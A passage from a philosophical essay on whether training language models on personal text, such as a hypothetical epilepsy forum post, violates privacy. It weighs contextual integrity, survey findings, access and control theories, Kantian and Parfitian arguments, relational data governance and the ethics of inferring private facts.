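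This doesn't show that learning the pattern is wrong in itself, since a doctor could use it to recognise epilepsy earlier. In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum suggests applying the norms for the inferred fact rather than those for the data it came from. If Target infers a pregnancy from purchases of vitamins and toiletries, the norms for pregnancy apply. Likewise, if an employer infers epilepsy from emails it was entitled to read, the norms for medical information still apply. That gives Harrow a complaint against her employer that doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model.

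Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they point to medicine, where a patient signs a consent form only after experts have judged that a study is worth its risks. They argue that in data analysis, by contrast, almost anything becomes permissible once someone has consented or a company has removed the names. If developers followed the medical model, someone would have to judge whether a training run was justified before anyone offered Harrow an opt-out form.

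### Text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues apply contextual integrity to language models and reach a much stricter conclusion, that developers should train only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. An author may not have meant a text for everyone, even if anyone can read it. Some people make posts public by accident, and others publish leaked emails or home addresses specifically to violate someone's privacy.

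Brown and colleagues don't think asking permission would solve the problem. Even experts only partly understand what a model may reveal, so ordinary users can't make an informed choice. A secret also often belongs to several people, and all of them would have to agree. They would still let people adapt a model to their own private messages, as long as nobody else used the adapted version.

Their rule would allow training on Wikipedia and probably exclude Harrow's forum. The rule is appealing because nobody who writes an encyclopedia article expects it to stay within a small group. But it depends on the intentions of the writer, who may be writing about someone else. Harrow's neighbour may well have meant his blog post about her epilepsy for the whole world. Developers could follow the rule and still train on information that Harrow never wanted to be public. Brown and colleagues also admit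 that it is hard to separate text meant for the public from the rest.

Brown and colleagues also treat privacy as violated when information leaves its acceptable context, without asking whether the new flow might be justified. Nissenbaum's theory includes this further step, at which training on a health forum might be approved.

Omitting the second step is common in research on language models. The critical article *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* reports that scientists who discuss the theory understand it to varying degrees but never dissent from it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, examined nine papers that use it to assess language models. They checked whether each paper:

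- treats privacy as appropriate flow, which only one did;
- judges flows by the norms of a social setting, which none did;
- specifies all five parameters, which seven did;
- assesses whether the norms themselves are legitimate, which none did.

Most of the papers instead measured things like whether a model leaked sensitive details or complied with a health privacy law. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that laws are not the same as norms. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal and still violate her privacy. They also object to using survey answers as norms, because a norm can serve the common good even when many people dislike it, as with the duty to report diseases.

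Although the nine papers are about chatbots and agents in use, the criticism matters for training too, because it limits what anyone can conclude from the surveys.

### What people say they expect

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their conversations, and rated how appropriate this was from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether anyone had asked for consent. The average rating was 37.6.

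| Change in the scenario | Estimated effect on the rating | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Training future AI models, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.4 | No |
| Personalising advertising, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.7 | No |
| An insurance company receives the chats, instead of a hospital | +0.3 | No |
| Nobody tells the user about the collection, instead of asking for consent first | −4.2 | Yes |
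| The chats are not anonymised | −1.4 | Yes |
| Identifying details are left in | −2.0 | Yes |

The estimated difference between people's ratings of training and personalised advertising was only about a third of a point. Advertising is directed at individuals and training isn't, so the small difference suggests that people didn't find this very reassuring. Safeguards raised ratings slightly. For a big American technology company that trains future models on all of someone's chats, the estimates add up to a rating of about 42 if it asks for consent, anonymises the chats and removes identifying details, and about 35 if it does none of this and doesn't tell the user. Both ratings are on the disapproving side of neutral.

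Participants were more willing to share when they got something back. Asked whether they would let chatbots use their chat history to give more personalised answers, they averaged 63 out of 100. The questions were worded differently, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the result fits the idea that people may prefer a use that is about them and helps them to one that is about nobody in particular.

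The experiment's results also fit poorly with contextual integrity. Nissenbaum cites two large studies in which people paid attention to all five parameters, but participants in this experiment rated a hospital and an insurer about the same. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing chats with anyone, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions they care about. With seven details changing across 30 scenarios, some participants may also have stopped reading closely. The results are about private chats, which participants considered more sensitive than social media posts, so people might judge training on public forum posts less harshly.

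There is some evidence that people expect companies to analyse what they post. *Impressively Scary* (2025), a study of 21 social media users, found that participants expected platforms to apply machine learning to what they deliberately provided, such as posts and likes. However, the study was about models inside social media apps, and someone who expects an app to choose videos for her may not expect it to train a general model.

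Other users were surprised. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collected complaints about AI from social media, including one from a person who had "only just found out" that two years of comments and posts had gone into model training. Another person tried to opt out and was asked for screenshots proving that the company's models had their personal information. Complaints like these show that some people shared their writing under norms that, as they understood them, didn't include training. We can't tell from them how many people feel this way, since people who don't mind training have little reason to post about it.

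### A practice without a baseline

We can't say that training breaks a norm without knowing what the norm was. When Harrow wrote her post, the forum probably had norms about quoting members elsewhere or contacting them privately. It may have had none about training general models, because nobody there had thought of it.

Whether training breaks a norm depends largely on which older practice one compares it to. If training is like a visitor reading the forum, learning something and later advising a friend, it breaks no norm. OpenAI relies on this comparison when it likens ChatGPT to a well-read teacher. Another possible comparison is to search engines, which people have mostly accepted, but a search engine sends readers back to the forum, where they can see who is speaking and why. If training is like a stranger copying every thread into a private archive, most members would probably object.

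Nissenbaum recognises that many new practices have no reasonable precursor. In those cases, she writes, one can go straight to the second step and judge the new flow by its effects on interests, values and the purposes of the setting. This is sensible, but it makes the theory much less useful to Harrow, because it drops the presumption in favour of existing norms, which required the company to justify the change. Her interests are instead weighed against those of the company and its users from the start, much as they are in European law.

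Waiting for norms to settle is risky, because if developers train on forums for long enough, people will come to expect it, and the theory could then protect the practice as an established norm. The Cologne court saw a similar problem when it refused to treat web scraping as something users should have expected, since the scraping might be abusive. Nissenbaum accepts that some norms survive only because they suit the powerful, and hopes that the second step will expose them.

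Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that researchers, governments and industry could work out norms for new flows of information together. Members of Harrow's forum would need to be represented too, since they know best why they wrote to each other.

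## Is a person wronged by being one sample among many?

Suppose a developer copies Ines Harrow's forum post, trains a model on it along with billions of other texts, and then deletes the copy. No employee reads the post, the model reveals nothing about her, and nobody uses the model to make a decision about her. Even without settled norms about training, one can still ask whether Harrow has a complaint in this case, which is the one most favourable to developers.

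Harrow could complain that training harmed her, meaning that it left her worse off, or that it wronged her, meaning that the developer failed in a duty it owed her. Either can happen without the other. Someone who takes your car at night and returns it before breakfast with a full tank wrongs you but leaves you no worse off. A better bakery that opens next to yours harms you but breaches no duty to you. Even if training neither harms nor wrongs Harrow, she might have a claim to a share of the developer's earnings or to a say in what it builds. Similarly, residents can have a claim to a say in where a new tram line goes, even if no possible route would wrong them.

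### One post in fifty billion

The simplest defence of training is that Harrow's post makes no difference. The model would behave almost identically without it, since it is one part in fifty billion of the data, and another post about seizures could take its place.

This is a good reason to think that training doesn't harm her. It also limits the share she could expect. If a developer set aside $1 billion for everyone whose text it used and divided the money by token, she would get two cents.

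The conclusion that the developer doesn't wrong Harrow requires the further premise that a use can wrong someone only if it makes a noticeable difference. That premise is false, because a bank employee who takes a penny from each of a million accounts steals from every customer, even though none of them notices and he could have picked other accounts. But the customers have a right to their pennies, and it is less clear that Harrow has a right over this use of her post.

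Some posts are also harder to replace than others. If Harrow's post is the only one that describes seizures set off by music, Feldman's work on rare examples suggests that it might make a difference to the model. If the post is dispensable, the developer has little reason to refuse her request to leave it out.

### When nobody reads the post

Philosophers disagree about whether people lose privacy only when someone accesses their information or as soon as they lose control over it. Macnish (2018) defends the access account in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*. He was responding to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations that American and British intelligence agencies had collected internet and phone data in bulk, most of which no analyst would ever read.

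Macnish imagines leaving his diary in a café and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him truthfully that she kept it shut. He lost control of the diary, but he thinks he lost no privacy, because nobody read it. He draws the same conclusion about governments that collect data without accessing it. In *Mass Surveillance*, he argues that even automated processing of such data involves no significant loss of privacy.

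Training is automated too, so this helps developers if only human access counts. That premise is doubtful. If a program scanned Harrow's medical file and rejected her job application because of her epilepsy, it would be strange to say that her privacy was intact because no person saw the file. A better version of the access account would count a machine's access when the machine responds to facts about a particular person. Ordinary training still would not count in the favourable case, since the program adjusts its weights and moves on to the next batch without treating Harrow in any particular way.

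Macnish still thinks bulk collection can be harmful. In another version of his story, the stranger never opens the diary but pretends she has, and demands £100,000 from him to keep quiet. He loses no privacy, yet he is much worse off than if she had read it and said nothing. He also borrows an analysis of risk that asks who bears the burden of a decision, who benefits and who decides. While he has the diary, he fills all three roles. Once the stranger has it, she decides and may benefit, while he bears the burden. Macnish considers this a serious ethical worry even if she never opens the diary.

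A developer that holds Harrow's post is in a similar position to the stranger, although its users also benefit, possibly including Harrow. Even if nothing goes wrong, she can't check that, and she may stop writing about her seizures as a precaution. So even on the account of privacy that suits developers best, she can object to the risk. Lundgren treats such risks as part of privacy itself, and explains people's intuitions about control by a right to protection against certain risks.

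### What kind of control?

On a simple control account, the developer violates Harrow's privacy as soon as it copies her post without asking. But this account also implies that Macnish lost privacy when he left his diary in the café. Critics also raise the opposite problem, that someone who freely tells a friend everything about himself exercises full control, so a control theorist seems committed to saying that he has kept all his privacy.

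Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, answers both objections by redefining "control". In an example he takes from John Locke, a man happily stays in a room to talk to someone he likes, unaware that the door is locked. The man couldn't have left, but he stays by his own free decision, and that is an important kind of control. Menges calls the privacy version "source control". Roughly, you keep your privacy as long as any personal information that reaches others does so through your own free choice. On this view, the diary's owner has lost no privacy, because the stranger hasn't read the diary, even though he can't stop her from doing so. The philosopher Peter Railton also lost no privacy when he chose to describe his depression in a public lecture. Menges thinks it is at least as natural to say that Railton included his audience in his private life as to say that he lost privacy.

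Like Railton, Harrow chose to tell her story. But Menges adds that people who don't understand how a website works may lack full control over what they disclose there, and someone who wrote on a forum years ago could hardly have foreseen general models. So whether Harrow lost privacy depends on whether her information reached anyone new. If having a copy on its server counts as the company receiving the information, then it reached the company without her choosing this. If someone or something has to take the information in as a fact about her, it reached nobody new, and Menges's account gives the same result as Macnish's.

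So the version of the control account that deals best with the unread diary gives Harrow a weaker case than the simple version does. She could instead claim a right to control how others use her information, whether or not we call it privacy. But she can't have a right to control every use, because then a forum member would need her permission to learn from her post and advise a friend. To defend a narrower right, she would have to explain why training is worse than what the forum member does.

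### Using someone merely as a means

Harrow might also object that the developer simply used her. Immanuel Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never treat people merely as means, but always as ends too. You use a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but not merely as a means, because he took the job for reasons of his own. Kant's example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. The lender can't agree to what he is doing, because his plan only works if she doesn't know about it.

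The philosopher Onora O'Neill takes Kant to mean that people must have a genuine chance to consent or refuse. Harrow had no such chance when a crawler copied her post without notice to her, but Meta's users did, because Meta notified them and let them object.

But having no chance to refuse can't by itself make a use wrong. A traffic engineer doesn't wrong drivers by counting their cars without asking, and a lost tourist doesn't wrong commuters by following them to the station. The dishonest borrower is different because he has to deceive the lender. So it matters how a developer would respond if Harrow found out and objected. If it would leave her post out of its next model, it gives her refusal some weight. If it would ignore her, or if it hid the crawling because it expected people to object, it treats her much more as the borrower treats the lender.

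A developer could reply that it uses a text, not a person. This is partly right, since the developer mostly needs English prose and doesn't care who wrote it. But it still depends on something Harrow chose to write for particular readers.

Even if the developer regards Harrow as a mere means, it may not wrong her. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who regards a coffee seller as no more than a vending machine. The gangster would rob her if it were worth the trouble, but he pays for his coffee because that is easier. Parfit thought the gangster's attitude was wrong but buying the coffee was not. Similarly, a developer's indifference to Harrow doesn't make its training wrong. The mere-means argument is convincing when a developer deceives people or overrides their refusal, but it doesn't apply to training in general.

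### A duty to contribute

Some ethicists think people have a duty to take part in medical research. John Harris defended this duty in *Scientific Research is a Moral Duty* (2005) on the grounds that research prevents serious suffering and that people who accept its benefits without ever contributing are free riders. Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer argued in 2009 that medical knowledge is a public good, which everyone can use and should help to produce. If people can have a duty to accept a small risk in a drug trial, asking them to leave an old forum post in a training set seems a very small demand.

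This argument works only if training produces something like a public good. Any doctor can use the published results of a trial, whereas a company that keeps its weights secret and charges for access has made a product. A university or a developer that releases its weights openly has a better case. It is also fairer to accuse someone who uses a chat assistant every day of free riding than to accuse Harrow, if she never uses one.

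More importantly, your duty to give something doesn't entitle others to take it. You may have a duty to donate to famine relief, but a charity can't take the money without your consent. Governments collect taxes for public goods without asking each taxpayer, but voters can replace the legislature that sets the taxes. Harrow has no comparable influence over a developer.

The argument also conflicts with the defence that her post makes no difference. If her post contributes nothing, she can hardly have a duty to contribute it. A developer could answer that tiny contributions add up to something valuable, but would then have to accept that tiny losses may add up too.

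### Harms too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button once. Each press increases the electric current to all of a thousand victims by too little for any of them to feel. After a thousand presses, the victims are in severe pain. No torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but Parfit concludes that they all act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people.

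Shelly Kagan later argued that small steps can't add up to a perceptible harm unless at least one of them makes a noticeable difference. Each torturer therefore risks being the one who causes that difference, so the argument doesn't excuse them.

Developers have even less of an excuse than Parfit's torturers, since a single company copies all the posts in its training set. It can't defend itself by saying that each post has a negligible effect while ignoring the effect of using them all.

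Parfit's principle is sound, but one still has to show that the total effect of training is bad. If crawling made members of Harrow's forum write less, the forum could slowly decline even if copying any single post changed nothing. But benefits add up in the same way. Parfit also imagined a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand thirsty men in a desert. Each donor gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, but together they relieve the men's thirst.

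It also shifts the complaint from contributors to whoever suffers the total effect. If the forum declines, a newly diagnosed man who needs it has a complaint even if he never posted. Harrow, as a member of the forum, has the same complaint whether or not the crawler copied anything she wrote.

### Power over people who gave no data

Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) builds a theory of data law around effects like these. She argues that powerful technology companies mainly want insights about populations, not about the individuals who supply the data. Developers say nearly the same thing to reassure people, but Viljoen treats it as a reason for much more public control.

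Her theory distinguishes vertical from horizontal relations. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of someone who uploads a photo of a new dog to Instagram. The user has a vertical relation with Instagram, shaped by the terms of service, and horizontal relations with other people who share relevant traits, because a company can apply to them what it learned from the user. The LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* describes a woman who willingly lets Google collect her data, perhaps for a wage. Google can then use facts about her, such as that she likes cats and lets her phone battery die, to profile other people like her, whom her consent doesn't cover.

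In a shorter essay, *Socializing Data Value*, Viljoen criticises both reforms that give individuals more control over their data and reforms that pay them for it. She thinks both overlook the purpose of data production in a digital economy, which is to relate people to each other as members of populations. Harrow's case supports this view. If Harrow opted out or accepted two cents for her post, that wouldn't protect a job applicant who never wrote online but whose emails resemble those of people with epilepsy.

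Viljoen's argument depends on the premise that people can have a legitimate interest in data that isn't about them, because someone may use it to act on them. The premise seems right, but it doesn't show that a developer wrongs Harrow by including her post. In the favourable case nobody uses the model against her, and she has less reason to complain that someone could than she would if someone did. The applicant's complaint is stronger, but it would be just as strong if Harrow had gladly donated her post.

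The premise supports a claim to a say in how data is used. Viljoen proposes treating data as a democratic medium, so that public institutions judge which uses serve people as equals. She also considers socially beneficial data production, so she isn't arguing that companies or governments should always collect less data. A public body might approve a model that helps people recognise epilepsy and forbid employers to screen applicants with it. But Harrow's voice in such a body might count for as little as her post does in the training set. She and the applicant could still be outvoted, though someone would have had to consider their interests, which no one has to do now.

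### Learning a private fact by inference

The favourable case also leaves out what happens when someone learns a private fact from a statistical pattern. Suppose an employer uses a general model to infer from Harrow's emails that she has epilepsy. Nobody leaked anything, and the employer was entitled to read the emails.

In a 1975 article, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that people can waive their right to privacy by accident, for example by leaving a private picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, disagree because they think people can only waive a right intentionally. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to promote medical research without realising that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates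 her privacy, since she meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis.

This view forbids less than it might seem to. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right if he met her at a party and deliberately worked out her diagnosis from her stories. But they allow other considerations to justify an infringement, as when a detective investigates a suspect. They also limit the duty to information that one has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. By this standard, detecting flu from people's tweets is probably acceptable, but detecting suicidal thoughts is not. They therefore object to Samaritans Radar, an app that a British charity launched in 2014 and withdrew nine days later.

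The employer clearly fails this standard, but training is harder to judge. Rumbold and Wilson say they don't settle what happens when someone combines data about many people without trying to identify any of them. Their argument doesn't obviously extend to this case, because a developer that learns how people with epilepsy tend to write hasn't yet inferred anything about Harrow.

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) rejects their view even for the employer. His Inference Principle holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, a data scientist trains a model on public databases and finds that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. He then infers how his neighbour votes, because the neighbour has told him he owns one. The neighbour wanted to keep his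 politics private, but Mainz sees no violation, since every step was legitimate.

Mainz's reasoning depends on the premise, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of property, that legitimate steps from a legitimate starting point can't lead to a violation. Parfit's example of the torturers casts doubt on this premise by showing that steps which seem harmless one by one can be wrong together, although the example is about harm and Mainz's principle is about privacy rights. Mainz also concedes that companies may have obtained much of their data illegitimately, in which case his principle doesn't apply to that data. Developers who rely on the principle would therefore still have to show that they were entitled to copy Harrow's post.

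Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, a dissertation on the morality of privacy, compares inference with more familiar intrusions, such as X-raying someone's safe. If the X-ray is wrong because the owner may suffer when others know what is inside, working out the contents statistically can be wrong for the same reason. Mainz can reply that the X-ray is an illegitimate way to get information, whereas the inference may use only legitimate information. But that reply doesn't answer Munch's point that the owner may have the same interests at stake in both cases.

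An inference usually gives only a probability, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of staff have epilepsy, and that a model flags the emails of half of them and of 1% of everyone else. If it flags Harrow, the probability that she has epilepsy is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

The employer doesn't know that she has epilepsy, and about two in three of the people flagged don't have it. But its estimate of the chance that she does has risen from 1% to 34%, which could be enough for it to pass her over for a promotion. Munch argues that we can have reason to care how confident others are about our private affairs, even when they fall short of full belief, and calls this "credal privacy". The example supports him, though the comparison with an X-ray is most convincing when the inference is about as reliable as an X-ray.

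Munch and Mainz argue in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* that even if such inferences can wrong people, Harrow doesn't wrong others with epilepsy by posting and so helping a model learn the pattern. Except in special cases, such as identical twins who share genetic data, people can't know what others will be able to infer from what they disclose, so it would be unfair to blame them for it. For the same reason, they argue, people who share information about themselves don't thereby waive any rights they have against inferences. This is in tension with Mainz's earlier paper, which held that a person who waives her right over some information also waives it over whatever follows from it.

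Munch and Mainz treat database owners differently, because professionals can find out how others might re-identify people in anonymised data and reduce the risk. The same reasoning applies to developers. Harrow can't predict what a model will learn from her post and millions of others, but before releasing a model, its developer can test whether it infers illnesses from ordinary emails.
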